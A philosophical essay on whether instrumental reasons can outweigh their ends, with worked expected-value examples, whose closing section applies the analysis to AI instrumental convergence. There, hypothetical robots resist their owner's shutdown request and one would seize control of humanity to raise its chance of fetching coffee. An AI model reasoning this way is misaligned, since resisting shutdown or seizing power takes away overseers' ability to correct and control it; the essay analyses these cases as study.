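# Whether instrumental reasons can outweigh the goals they serve

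## What the bound says and where it comes from

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps bring about something else. Someone who has reason to avoid toothache has an instrumental reason to visit the dentist, and the visit matters only because it prevents toothache. It is natural to think that an instrumental reason weighs no more than the end or ends from which it derives, a limit called the bound. It is also natural to think that the reason weighs less when the means is not certain to bring about its end, and this loss of weight is called attenuation.

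Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different ends would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources, and so would tend to pursue them. It seems to conflict with the bound because it describes agents that cling to survival or power even when their ends are modest, as though the means had come to outweigh those ends.

### Ends, means and weight

The dentist example comes from Kiesewetter and Gertken's *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?* (2020), and it illustrates the main terms. Freedom from toothache is the end, which the patient has reason to bring about for its own sake. Visiting the dentist is the means, an action that makes the end more likely. Her reason to avoid toothache is a final reason because it does not derive from any further end. Her reason to visit the dentist is an instrumental reason because she has it only in virtue of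 the visit being a means to something else she has reason to do.

Philosophers use "means" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts flicking a switch as a means to lighting a room, playing one measure as a means to playing the sonata, registering for a conference as a means to attending it, and vaccination as a means to finishing the school year, since illness might otherwise have prevented that. A means doesn't have to guarantee its end, as long as it has some chance of helping to achieve it.

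A reason's weight is how strongly it counts compared with other reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, her promise outweighs her need for rest. Philosophers disagree about whether weights have exact numerical values. The calculations below assume that they do, as do most attempts to work out how much of the reason for an end passes to the means.

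### Raz's facilitative principle

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Joseph Raz (2005) calls this step from ends to means the facilitative principle. According to the principle, someone with an undefeated reason to do something has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the available plans that would facilitate it. A person with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive, take the train, take the bus, or get a lift from a friend, but not to do all four. The plan has to be workable. If a strike has stopped flights to Easter Island, a grandson with reason to visit his grandmother there today still has that reason, but he has no reason to buy a plane ticket.

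Raz supports the principle with the case of Annabel, who cares only about her career and is indifferent to feeding her two-year-old. She still has reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to grant this while denying that she has reason to buy food. Her reason to buy food comes from the worth of feeding the child, not from her own goals. Raz also holds that a would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to buy poison by making the killing his goal. Philosophers who ground reasons in desires would disagree about the murderer. The bound is compatible with both views, because it limits the weight of the means by the weight of the end, whatever gives the end that weight.

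Raz also describes the intuition behind the bound, which is that the value of the means derives from the value of the ends, so any reasons to take the means must be the reasons for the ends or derive from them. If all the weight comes from the end, the reason for the means cannot outweigh the reason for the end. But the facilitative principle itself requires only that some reason pass from the end to the means, without fixing its strength. Raz adds that the overall case for a plan may differ in strength from the case for the action it facilitates, since plans have advantages and drawbacks of their own. For example, a traveller who loves trains has a reason to take the train that has nothing to do with reaching Oxford. The bound applies only to the part of the case for a means that comes from the end.

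### Deriving the bound from expected value

An amount requires probabilities. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, with the results added together. Suppose that saving a patient is worth 100 and that sterilising the instruments raises the patient's chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.9. Operating with sterile instruments then has an expected value of 90, and operating without them has an expected value of 60. The reason to sterilise weighs the difference, 30. In general:

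weight of the means = value of the end × (chance of the end with the means − chance without it)

The baseline is the chance of achieving the end without the means. Chances range from 0 to 1, so the means can raise the chance by at most 1, and its weight is at most the value of the end. The weight equals that value only when the end is certain with the means and impossible without it.

A second route to the same result shows why no assignment of probabilities can avoid it. Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, calculates the expected difference in value between two acts. For each state the world might be in, the value of what one act would produce is subtracted from the value of what the other would produce, and the difference is multiplied by the probability of that state. The expected difference is the sum of these products. Assuming that sterilising never kills a patient who would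 otherwise have lived, there are three possible states in the surgeon's case.

| State of the world | Probability | Value if sterile | Value if not sterile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient lives either way | 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Patient lives only if the instruments are sterile | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Patient dies either way | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average difference is 0.3 × 100, or 30 again. In no state does sterilising gain more than one saved patient, and an average of numbers that never exceed 100 cannot exceed 100. (The paper that Schwarz discusses, Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, gives "weight" another meaning: how much learning a fact would change the expected difference.)

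The calculation assumes that the two acts differ only in their effect on this one end. The time sterilising takes is a separate reason against it. A means that serves several ends gets weight from each of them, as a later section discusses. Philosophers also disagree about the formula. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, likewise multiplies the weight of the end by a rise in its probability, but he measures the rise from a different baseline. Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, prefers a ratio to a difference.

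Even so, the formula gives sensible answers in two cases that cause trouble for simpler principles. Professor Procrastinate, whom Jackson and Pargetter invented in 1986, ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that she will very probably write it. Suppose the review is worth 50, and the chance of its appearing after an acceptance is 0.1 for Procrastinate and 0.9 for Dispatch. His reason to accept weighs 5 and hers weighs 45, although accepting is necessary for both. In the other case, a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve the pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it into a third, which would also relieve the pain. The doctor seems to have no reason to give the second drug, even though it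 would be part of the cause of the relief. The formula likewise gives this reason no weight, since the chance of relief is 1 with or without the second drug.

Benjamin Kiesewetter disputes that verdict on Procrastinate. He has argued that if Procrastinate ought to write the review, then Procrastinate ought to accept the commission too. Some philosophers also hold that a reason passes to a necessary means with its full force, so Procrastinate's reason to accept would weigh 50 rather than 5. This view challenges the claim about attenuation but is consistent with the bound, because full force is the maximum the bound allows.

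Letting reasons pass to every means has the awkward consequence that we can have reasons for terrible acts, but the bound limits how much those reasons weigh. Kiesewetter and Gertken imagine a president with a mild headache who could end it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. If reasons pass to every means, he has a reason to launch. Mark Schroeder answers such cases by saying that the reason exists, and that it sounds absurd to mention it only because other reasons massively outweigh it. Kiesewetter and Gertken doubt this, because we happily say that there is a reason to save one valuable painting even when the alternative is to save a thousand. Whoever is right, the bound implies that any reason the headache gives the president to launch weighs no more than his reason to relieve it.

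### Chains of means

Many means serve their ends through other means. Suppose that a rural clinic has run out of antivenom and a patient with a snakebite will die without it. If the doctor phones for a courier, the antivenom has a 0.8 chance of arriving in time, and once it arrives it has a 0.5 chance of saving the patient. With the patient's life again worth 100, the reason to inject the antivenom weighs 50 and the reason to make the call weighs 40, because the call has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of saving the patient. Reasons weaken quickly over long chains. If each of ten steps has a 0.9 chance of succeeding, the reason to take the first has about 35 per cent of the end's weight.

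When the baselines are above zero, the rises in probability multiply instead. Suppose the call raises the chance of having antivenom from 0.1 to 0.9, and antivenom raises the chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.7. The call then raises the chance of survival from 0.25 to 0.65, a rise of 0.8 × 0.5, which is again 0.4.

This shortcut works only if each step affects the end solely through the next one. Ryan Millsap's example of Kenny the baker shows how it can fail. Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is a perfectly reliable way of baking a loaf, and baking a loaf is necessary for the display, so a link-by-link calculation favors the giant loaf. But the giant loaf uses up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. Kiesewetter and Gertken give a more extreme example. You have reason to make your friend happy, and buying him a present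 would do it. Stealing his money is a means to buying the present, and killing him is a means to stealing his money. They avoid this problem by letting instrumental reasons derive only from final reasons, never from one another. The formula has the same effect as long as the chances in it are chances of the end itself, because baking the giant loaf leaves no chance of a complete display and killing your friend leaves no chance of making him happy.

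### Three things "outweigh" can mean

The question whether an instrumental reason can outweigh the goal it serves runs together three different comparisons.

One comparison is between the reason and its own end, which the reason cannot outweigh. The reason to sterilise weighs 30, while saving the patient is worth 100. Ordinarily the two do not compete, since the surgeon sterilises in order to save the patient. They conflict only when the means makes the end less likely. If the patient is bleeding so fast that the delay would cut the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.2, sterilising is no longer a means to saving him, and the formula gives it a weight of minus 40.

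An instrumental reason can, however, outweigh a different end that matters less than the one it serves. If getting home in time for dinner is worth 10 to the surgeon for its own sake, the reason to sterilise outweighs it by 30 to 10.

Finally, an instrumental reason can outweigh a small share of an end now by serving a larger share of the same end later. Suppose a hospital could install a better steriliser by closing its operating theatre for a day, giving up an operation that would certainly save one patient, worth 100. The steriliser would raise the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.9 for each of the next twenty patients, so the reason to install it weighs 20 × 30, or 600. The hospital should close the theatre, even though on that day alone it would seem to be neglecting the sick for the sake of equipment. The bound still holds, because the steriliser serves the survival of all twenty patients,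 which is worth 2,000.

### Facts, evidence and belief

The formula uses probabilities, and a person's probabilities may be badly wrong. The standard example is in Williams, *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams finds it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he does. But if the man drinks it, his false belief explains why, and he acts rationally relative to that belief.

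Suppose a gin and tonic is worth 10 to him and there is no other way to get one. The label on the bottle makes it 99 per cent likely that the contents are gin, and he has no doubt that they are. The facts support a weight of 0, since petrol and tonic has no chance of being a gin and tonic. The evidence supports a weight of 9.9, and the man believes the weight is 10. People can also be unaware of reasons they do have. Parfit (2001) describes a dangerous treatment that would save your life, although you do not know that it would. Taking it would be irrational, yet it is what you have most reason to do. Bedke suggests that different kinds of probability may suit different purposes, subjective ones for a person deciding what to do and objective ones for someone giving advice.

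The bound holds for the facts, the evidence and the beliefs alike, as long as the chances and the value of the end both come from the same one of the three. But a weight based on one of them can exceed the end's value based on another. If the man with the bottle also overrates the drink and values it at 50, he will give mixing it an estimated weight of 50, five times what a real gin and tonic would be worth to him. His estimate is still within the bound, because he gives the means no more weight than he gives the end. Errors of this kind need not cancel out when an agent picks the plan that looks best out of several, as a later section shows.

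## Finishing a paper: rival measures of a means' weight

The weight of a means depends on the chance of the end with the means and the chance without it. The surgeon had only two options, so "without it" could only mean operating with unsterilised instruments. With three options, the phrase is ambiguous. In an example from Bedke, a writer wants to finish a paper and can stay home, go to the park or go to the movies. Her chance of finishing is 0.75 at home, 0.5 in the park and 0.25 at the movies. If she doesn't go to the park, her chance is 0.75 or 0.25, depending on whether she stays home or goes to the movies. How much reason the paper gives her to go to the park depends on which of these is the baseline.

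### The worst option and zero

Bedke compares every option with the one that makes the end least likely, which here is the movies. A simpler measure subtracts nothing and multiplies the value of the end by its chance given the option, so the baseline is zero. Bedke thinks the philosopher Niko Kolodny uses this second measure. Stegenga reads Kolodny differently, as stating when reasons pass to a means but not how much of them passes. If finishing the paper is worth 100, the weights are:

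| Option | Chance of finishing | Weight measured from the worst option | Weight measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0.75 | 50 | 75 |
| Go to the park | 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| Go to the movies | 0.25 | 0 | 25 |

The bound holds in both columns, as it would for any baseline that is itself a probability.

Which of these two measures we use doesn't affect what the writer should do. Switching from Bedke's measure to the other adds 25 to every option, so staying home beats the park by 25 on both. If the sunshine gives her a separate reason, worth 30, to go to the park, then the park wins by 55 to 50 on Bedke's measure and by 80 to 75 on the other.

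They do differ on whether finishing the paper gives her any reason to go to the movies. Measured from zero, it does, even though nothing she could do would be worse for the paper. Bedke finds it inapt to call going to the movies a means to finishing. In Stegenga's example, someone who drinks a lot of whiskey and ends the evening in a barfight will still probably live past midnight, but it would be absurd to call the barfight a means to doing so.

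Bedke's own measure also has a drawback, which he admits. Whether something is a means, and how good a means it is, depends on what else is available. If the cinema closes, the park becomes the worst option, so its weight falls from 25 to 0 and the weight of staying home falls from 50 to 25, even though the chance of finishing the paper under each option is unchanged. If the writer gains the option of deleting the file, which would leave no chance of finishing, the weight of staying home rises to 75. Bedke says he is conflicted and ranks the zero baseline a close second.

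Attenuation also differs slightly between the two measures. Suppose a library would make finishing certain. Going there weighs the full 100 when measured from zero, but only 75 when measured from going to the movies, because the writer would have had some chance of finishing whatever she did.

### Baselines that distort the comparison

Bedke considers several other baselines and rejects them all. One is the average chance of finishing the paper across the alternatives. The alternatives to the park are staying home and going to the movies, which average 0.5, so the park has no weight. If the chance at home then falls to 0.74, the average falls to 0.495 and the park becomes a means with a weight of 0.5. It seems wrong that the park becomes a means to finishing the paper because staying home has become a slightly worse one.

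Averaging can also lead to bad choices, because each option gets a different baseline. With the original chances, staying home weighs 37.5 and the park weighs 0, so the gap between them grows from 25 to 37.5. The writer with a separate reason of 30 to enjoy the sunshine would stay home, although the park is better by 5.

Another possible baseline is whatever the writer would otherwise do. Suppose she is going to a coffee shop, which gives her the same 0.75 chance of finishing as staying home, and she would otherwise go to the movies. Then going to the coffee shop weighs 50. But staying home weighs nothing, because if she doesn't stay home she goes to the coffee shop, which is just as good for the paper. The results are stranger if the alternative to the movies is doing nothing at all because she passes out, which would leave her a 0.15 chance of finishing. Going to the movies then becomes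 a means to finishing the paper. Bedke replies that she can't decide to go to the movies rather than pass out, and that a baseline should be something a person could choose.

Treating "refraining from staying home" as a separate option doesn't help. Bedke supposes that refraining from staying home would also give a 0.75 chance of finishing, while refraining from going to the park would give a 0.4 chance. Staying home then has no weight and going to the park has a weight of 10, because each is compared with a different alternative.

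Using her chance of finishing before she acts as the baseline doesn't change the gaps between the options, since the baseline is the same for each, but it does give odd weights. Suppose she is 90 per cent likely to stay home and 5 per cent likely to choose each of the others. Her overall chance of finishing is then about 0.71, and staying home weighs less than 4. If she were certain to stay home, it would weigh nothing. Kolodny objects that on this measure, the more likely people are to take a means, the less reason they have to take it. Using the status quo as the baseline raises a similar problem, because carrying on as before could then never be a means to anything, yet sometimes people are already doing the best thing they could do for their ends.

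### Helping to bring about an end

An end can be more likely when someone performs an action that isn't a means to it. Kolodny imagines a boxer who grits his teeth before every punch. He is more likely to land a punch when he has just gritted his teeth, but gritting his teeth isn't a means of landing one. Kolodny therefore requires that a means have some chance of helping to bring about the end. Bedke agrees about the boxer but instead requires that the action itself make the end more likely, which throwing the punch does but gritting his teeth does not.

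To show that the two requirements can favor different options, Bedke imagines that a rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead and the defenders have already fired one interceptor, which has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. They can do nothing more, fire a second interceptor, or send an electromagnetic pulse. The second interceptor would have a 0.5 chance of hitting if the first missed, raising the overall chance of success to 0.75. The pulse would have a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor reached it. If the pulse failed, the interceptor would still have its 0.5 chance, so the overall chance would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7.

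The second interceptor is the better choice, but it helps only if the first misses and it then hits, which has a chance of 0.25. The pulse has a 0.4 chance of helping. If weight depended on the chance of helping, and stopping the warhead were worth 100, the pulse would have a weight of 40 and the second interceptor 25. Measured from the worst option, the second interceptor has a weight of 25 and the pulse only 20, because half the time the pulse works, the first interceptor would have stopped the warhead anyway.

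Bedke allows that Kolodny may intend "helping" broadly enough to avoid this result. The argument counts against using the chance of helping as a weight, but not against the zero baseline, since the interceptor also scores higher when measured from zero, by 75 to 70. All three measures stay within the bound.

Bedke gives a more general argument against adding conditions of this kind. Suppose Alice has two independent ends, each worth 100. One action would raise the chance of the first end by 0.5 and of the second by 0.99, and another would raise the chance of each by 0.5. The first action is better, by 149 to 100. But if its effect on the second end failed some extra condition for being a means, it would get no weight from that end and would lose by 50 to 100. Alice would then choose the action that does less for the things she ultimately cares about.

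### Stegenga's likelihood ratio

Stegenga borrows his measure from the study of evidence, where philosophers ask how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. He takes the people who achieve the end and asks what proportion of them used the means, then divides this by the proportion among everyone else:

likelihood ratio = p(means | end) / p(means | no end)

Reasons pass to the means if the ratio is above 1, and the higher the ratio, the more they pass. In one of Stegenga's invented cases, 80 per cent of people who lose weight have been exercising, compared with 60 per cent of people who don't lose weight. The ratio is about 1.3, so exercise is a minor means to losing weight. In another, Tamara wants a tenure-track job in philosophy. People with doctorates from top-ranked universities hold 98 per cent of those jobs and 0.1 per cent of all others. The ratio is 980, and Stegenga says a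 ratio in the hundreds indicates "practical necessity".

He uses a lottery case to argue that his measure has an advantage over those based on a rise in probability. Of all rich people, 0.1 per cent got rich by winning the lottery, and 30 per cent of people who aren't rich have bought tickets. The ratio is 0.001 / 0.3, or 0.0033, so on his measure wanting to be rich gives no reason to buy a ticket. On a measure based on a rise in probability, it would give a very small reason, because a ticket makes wealth slightly more likely.

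This contrast rests on a mistake. The numerator should include every rich person who bought a ticket, whether or not it won. If the rich who made their money in other ways buy tickets as often as everyone else, about 30.07 per cent of the rich have bought one, and the ratio is about 1.002. Whether there is a reason never depends on which of the two kinds of measure we use. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio equals the odds of the end given the means divided by the overall odds of the end, so it is above 1 exactly when the means makes the end more likely than it is overall.

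The ratio doesn't measure how much reason passes to the means, because it has no upper limit. Suppose that in a population of 10 million, 100 people attain some rare end, or 1 in 100,000. All 100 of them used a certain means, and so did 1 in 1,000 of the rest, or about 10,000 people. The ratio is 1 / 0.001, or 1,000. But only 100 of the roughly 10,100 people who used the means attained the end, so their chance was just under 1 per cent. If the end is worth 100, the means weighs about 1, whether the baseline is zero or the worst option. Tamara's prospects may be no better, since we can't tell from a ratio of 980 how many philosophy jobs there are.

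Stegenga doesn't multiply his ratio by the value of the end. Doing so would break the bound, because a rare end worth 1 could give its means a weight of 1,000. But without some such step, the ratio can't be compared with the weight of the end or of any competing reason. It seems to measure relevance, meaning how strongly the means is associated with success.

His examples of diligent Deb and slacker Sara illustrate this. Both want to do well in a logic exam. Deb studies every night and Sara watches television, and Stegenga's ratio is barely above 1 for Deb but much higher for Sara. He thinks this fits the advice they need, because telling Deb to study would be facile. But suppose studying would raise either student's chance of doing well from 0.3 to 0.8, and Deb studies 99 times in 100 and Sara 10. The ratio is then about 1.03 for Deb and 7.4 for Sara, although both have the same amount to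 lose by not studying. If doing well is worth 100, Bedke's measure gives each of them a reason of 50. Deb doesn't need the advice, but that doesn't make her reason to study any weaker.

Stegenga adds two refinements. The first deals with means that work for some people and have the opposite effect on others. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. The pill might make thrombosis less likely in the population as a whole, while it would only increase a nun's risk. He suggests requiring either that the ratio be above 1 in every background context, or that it be above 1 in at least one and below 1 in none. Measures based on a rise in probability need the same refinement.

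The second refinement deals with means that are certain to work. If flipping a switch always lights the room, nobody left in the dark has flipped it, so the bottom of the ratio is zero and the ratio is undefined. One of Stegenga's solutions is to subtract the two proportions instead of dividing them. The difference can't exceed 1, so multiplying it by the value of the end would keep the weight within the bound. But the measure would still lose attenuation. For the rare end above, the difference is 1 − 0.001, or 0.999, which would give a weight of 99.9 to a means that fails more than 99 times in 100.

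### Professor Procrastinate and full transmission

In *Instrumental Normativity*, Kiesewetter bases his verdict about Professor Procrastinate on the general principle that people ought to take any means necessary for something they ought to do. It makes no difference how likely Procrastinate is to waste the commission, because he can write the review. Philosophers call this view possibilism because it makes what people ought to do depend on what they can do. Actualists hold that it can also depend on what they will actually do. The actualists Jackson and Pargetter conclude that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but also that he ought to decline.

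Kiesewetter objects that the reviewer can't both write the review and decline it. If he believed he ought to do each, he would have to either give up intending one, against his own judgment, or intend both while knowing they were incompatible. Either would be irrational, and Kiesewetter thinks true beliefs about what one ought to do should never force anyone to be irrational.

White (2017), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that such a person is already irrational because he fails to do what he thinks he should, and that his belief that he ought to decline is a response to that failure. Kiesewetter (2018), in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, answers that a belief can be a response to one failure and the source of another. He adds that the actualist verdict doesn't depend on the person's knowing he is failing. If someone ought to use a day off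 work to see his doctor but will waste it, he does no better by taking the day off, even if he has never realised that he ought to go.

The argument so far is about what people ought to do. Kiesewetter extends it to the weights of reasons with a principle about incompatible options. If two bands play on the same evening, a reason to see one is an equally strong reason not to see the other. Failing to take a necessary means is incompatible with achieving the end, so a reason for the end is an equally strong reason for the means. On this principle, Procrastinate's reason to accept has the full weight of 50.

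White's counterexample involves four equally good ways to achieve a goal, each sufficient on its own. The first three can be combined, but the fourth rules out the others. If there is a reason of weight 10 for each, the principle seems to produce three reasons of weight 10 against the fourth, and so to forbid an option as good as the others. Kiesewetter replies that the three reasons can't be added because they come from the same source. For example, if Anthony needs Bea's help with a bookshelf, then somebody needs Bea's help, but that doesn't give her a second reason to go.

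He concedes, however, that the principle needs changing. Someone who wants to see a concert can buy a ticket at either of two counters, and the existence of the second counter is no reason against using the first. His revised principle covers final reasons and reasons for steps that are part of every best way of acting on those final reasons. It excludes reasons for steps that people can skip without loss. White's criticism therefore limits the principle, but reasons still transmit fully to necessary means.

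The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose that accepting the review and never writing it would hold up the journal, which counts for 20 against accepting. If the chance of that happening is 0.9, the reason against accepting weighs 18. That outweighs an attenuated reason of 5 to accept, but not a full reason of 50.

Bedke's approach suggests why both figures are attractive. If Procrastinate's options are to accept or to decline, his future laziness is uncertain, and accepting weighs 5. If "accept and write the review" is also an option, that option makes the review certain and weighs 50. Bedke leaves open whether one way of listing the options is better than the others. The choice of list matters most when the uncertainty is about what the agent will do later. Someone deciding what to do this afternoon can hardly treat his own refusal to work as a fact outside his control, but an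 editor deciding whether to offer him the commission can. When success depends on luck, as with a lottery ticket, full transmission gives no reason to ignore the odds, since winning isn't something the buyer can simply do.

### The giant loaf and double counting

Full transmission stays within the bound at each step, but repeating the step can still lead to an absurd result, as the case of Kenny the baker shows. Suppose his display of bread and cake is worth 100. An ordinary loaf has a 0.9 chance of turning out well and leaves enough flour for a cake that is certain to succeed. The giant loaf is certain to turn out well but would use up all the flour.

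If weight passes from one means to the next, baking a loaf gets the display's full 100, because it is necessary for the display. The giant loaf then gets 100 from baking a loaf, and the ordinary loaf gets 90. If weight comes directly from the display instead, the giant loaf gets nothing and the ordinary loaf gets 90. The first calculation stays within the bound, since 100 is no more than the display is worth, but it gives the full 100 to the giant loaf, which ruins the display.

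Ryan Millsap, who invented Kenny, has a more extreme example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it in general terms, but it can be applied to the bakery. To put on the display, Kenny must, trivially, either put on the display or burn down the bakery. Burning down the bakery is a sufficient means to doing one or the other. So if reasons pass first to necessary means and then to sufficient means to those, Kenny has a reason to burn down the bakery, and anybody with a reason to do one thing has a reason to do everything.

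Passing weight along a chain can also break the bound if the same weight is counted twice. Suppose Kenny has no flour, and buying some would give him a 0.9 chance of a complete display. The display gives him a reason of weight 90 to buy flour. Baking an ordinary loaf also has a weight of 90, which also comes from the display. If that weight were passed on to buying flour as well, the reason to buy flour would have a weight of 180, almost twice what the display is worth. Kiesewetter's rule about Bea and the bookshelf prevents this, because both reasons come from the display and so can't be added.

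Bedke, like Kiesewetter and Gertken, avoids the problem by tracing every instrumental reason directly to an end. He notes that Kolodny's principle needs an extra clause to do the same. The case would be different if Kenny also wanted the loaf for his own supper, because the supper would be a second end with its own weight.

### Proportionalism

These measures take the value of the end as given. Humeans about reasons say that it comes from desire. In an example from Schroeder's *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007), Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Most Humeans add that a reason is weightier the stronger the desire behind it and the better the action promotes that desire. Schroeder calls this proportionalism. If promoting a desire means raising the chance that it is satisfied,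 proportionalism implies both the bound and attenuation, with the strength of the desire as the upper limit.

One of Schroeder's own examples fits it well. A driver wants to be home by six and also enjoys pretty scenery. Timely is an ugly route that will get him home by six, Scenic is a pretty one that won't, and Compromise is as pretty as Scenic and has a 0.5 chance of getting him home by six. Suppose he values being home by six at 40 and the scenery at 25. Timely then weighs 40, Scenic 25, and Compromise 20 + 25, or 45. If the chance on Compromise drops to 0.01, its weight falls to 25.4. He should then take Timely, though Compromise is still slightly better than Scenic.

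But Schroeder, who is a Humean, rejects proportionalism because of what it implies about other cases. Cousin Lucille wants above all to be a successful axe-murderer, so on this view she would have a very weighty reason to sharpen her axe. Aunt Margaret wants above all to recreate a photograph from a *Martha Stewart Living* catalogue on Mars. To do that she must build a spacecraft in her backyard, so proportionalism seems to imply that she ought to start. Attenuation partly answers the second case, since a backyard spacecraft has almost no chance of reaching Mars, but it doesn't answer the first, since Lucille's axe would work.

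Proportionalism also makes some reasons too weak. Everyone has a strong reason not to commit murder, including people who don't care about morality. Schroeder hopes to explain this by showing that acting morally promotes any desire a person might have, at least a little. But if it promotes their desires only a little, proportionalism implies that their reason is weak.

On his alternative, a reason is weighty if people ought to place a lot of weight on it when they deliberate. Its weight doesn't depend on the strength of a desire. If you see Tom Grabit leave the library with a book hidden under his shirt, you have a good reason to believe he stole it. If you then learn that he has an identical twin, you ought to place less weight on what you saw, and your reason becomes weaker.

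This leaves the bound without its usual support. Suppose a man cares only about coffee, and not murdering people helps him very slightly to get some. On Schroeder's theory, his desire for coffee could explain why he has a reason not to murder, and that reason could be far weightier than his reason to get coffee. A defender of the bound can reply that the desire explains only why he has the reason, and its weight comes from whatever makes it right to take murder so seriously. If so, the weight doesn't derive from the end and the bound doesn't apply to it. This reply is consistent, but a defender who gives it concedes that a desire can explain a reason without limiting its weight.

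Rieder (2016), in *Why I'm still a proportionalist*, argues that Humeans need not abandon proportionalism. He considers it the intuitive theory for them, so they should give it up only if it has a serious problem or a better rival, and he thinks Schroeder has shown neither. Humeans who keep proportionalism also keep the bound, but they still have to address Lucille's case.

Another proposal is that the agent's preferences, rather than the strength of single desires, determine the overall strength of reasons. Whether the bound holds then depends on the agent's preferences about risk. If they follow expected value, the earlier derivation applies unchanged. But someone who cared only about eating dinner, and preferred a half chance of it to a certainty of the same dinner, would have a stronger reason to take the chance than to take the dinner.

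## A robot that must stay switched on to fetch coffee

Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch a cup of coffee. Even if the robot has no interest in its own survival, the task gives it a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch anything once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in *Scientific American* in 2016.

### From almost any end to survival

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, trace the argument, which is older than the coffee example, to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro's argument implies that an AI system would have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, contrary to what some people have claimed. Even a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal.

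*Instrumental succession* explains that Omohundro used "drive" to mean only a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it. Some critics objected to the word because it suggests an urge.

Nick Bostrom restated the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that surviving, keeping its present goals, improving itself and acquiring resources would each improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.

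Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the robot has a 0.95 chance of delivering it if it stays on. If someone switches the robot off, nobody else will fetch the coffee, so the chance is 0. The reason to stay on weighs 1 × (0.95 − 0), or 0.95, which is slightly less than the coffee is worth.

The argument covers almost every end, but not all, because the weight of the robot's reason to stay on depends on what would happen without it. If a second robot would take over with a 0.9 chance of delivering the coffee, the first robot's reason to stay on would weigh only 0.05. If the second robot's chance were 0.99, the weight would be −0.04, and the first robot would have a reason to let someone switch it off. These figures assume that the first robot's end is for the coffee to arrive. If its end were to deliver the coffee itself, its reason to stay on would still weigh 0.95.

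Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. He considers whether an account based on probability, like the formula used here, or one based on fit would work.

### What competes with the coffee

Suppose the robot is halfway to the kitchen when its owner asks it to switch off. Whether it complies depends on what else it has reason to do. The table compares four robots, each with a 0.95 chance of finishing its task if it stays on and no chance if it switches off.

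| Value of the task | Final weight of obeying the request | Weight of staying on | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 1 | 5 | 0.95 | Complies |
| Coffee, 1 | 0 | 0.95 | Resists |
| Coffee, 0.001 | 0 | 0.00095 | Resists |
| Medicine, 100 | 5 | 95 | Resists |

The reason to stay on is within the bound in every row. The two robots with no end besides coffee resist because nothing counts against staying on, so any positive weight is enough. Attenuation doesn't change this. If such a robot had only a 1 in 100 chance of keeping its owner away from the switch, its reason to try would weigh 0.0095, and it would still try. A robot may therefore fight hard to stay on even if its reason to do so is tiny.

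The bound does limit behaviour once a robot has a second end. If obeying is worth 5 and the coffee is worth 1, no plan for getting the coffee can justify disobeying, because no means to the coffee can have a weight above 1. The robot carrying medicine places the same value on obeying, but its task is worth 100, so it disobeys.

### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that Bostrom's statement combines two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad argues that supporting fears of an AI catastrophe requires a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that agents would be likely to pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower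 humanity if they succeeded.

He illustrates the gap between them with a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. If the money were worth 40 to him and those other ends counted 500 against the robbery, his reason to take the money would still weigh 40, but it would be outweighed.

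Staying on makes coffee more likely whether or not the robot values obedience, so Goal Realization holds for both kinds of robot. But only a robot that cares only about coffee pursues survival against its owner's wishes. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires much more. Suppose that seizing control of humanity would raise the chance of coffee from 0.95 to 0.96 by removing everyone who might interrupt, a gain worth 0.01. A robot with no other goal would seize control if it could, but a robot that gave a weight of even 0.02 to leaving people in charge would not.

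Thorstad also notes that people pursue money and power to very different degrees. He hopes for a monthly salary, few people rob banks, and fewer still seek permanent control over everyone else. He thinks most people would find world domination unappealing, even if they had a good chance of achieving it.

### Building in the other ends

An AI system will have the ends that stop Thorstad from robbing banks only if its designers or its training give it those ends. Thorstad says that Joe Carlsmith, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales defend the argument that AI systems will seek power in this way. They expect people to deploy misaligned systems, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and expect some of those systems to seek power over humans.

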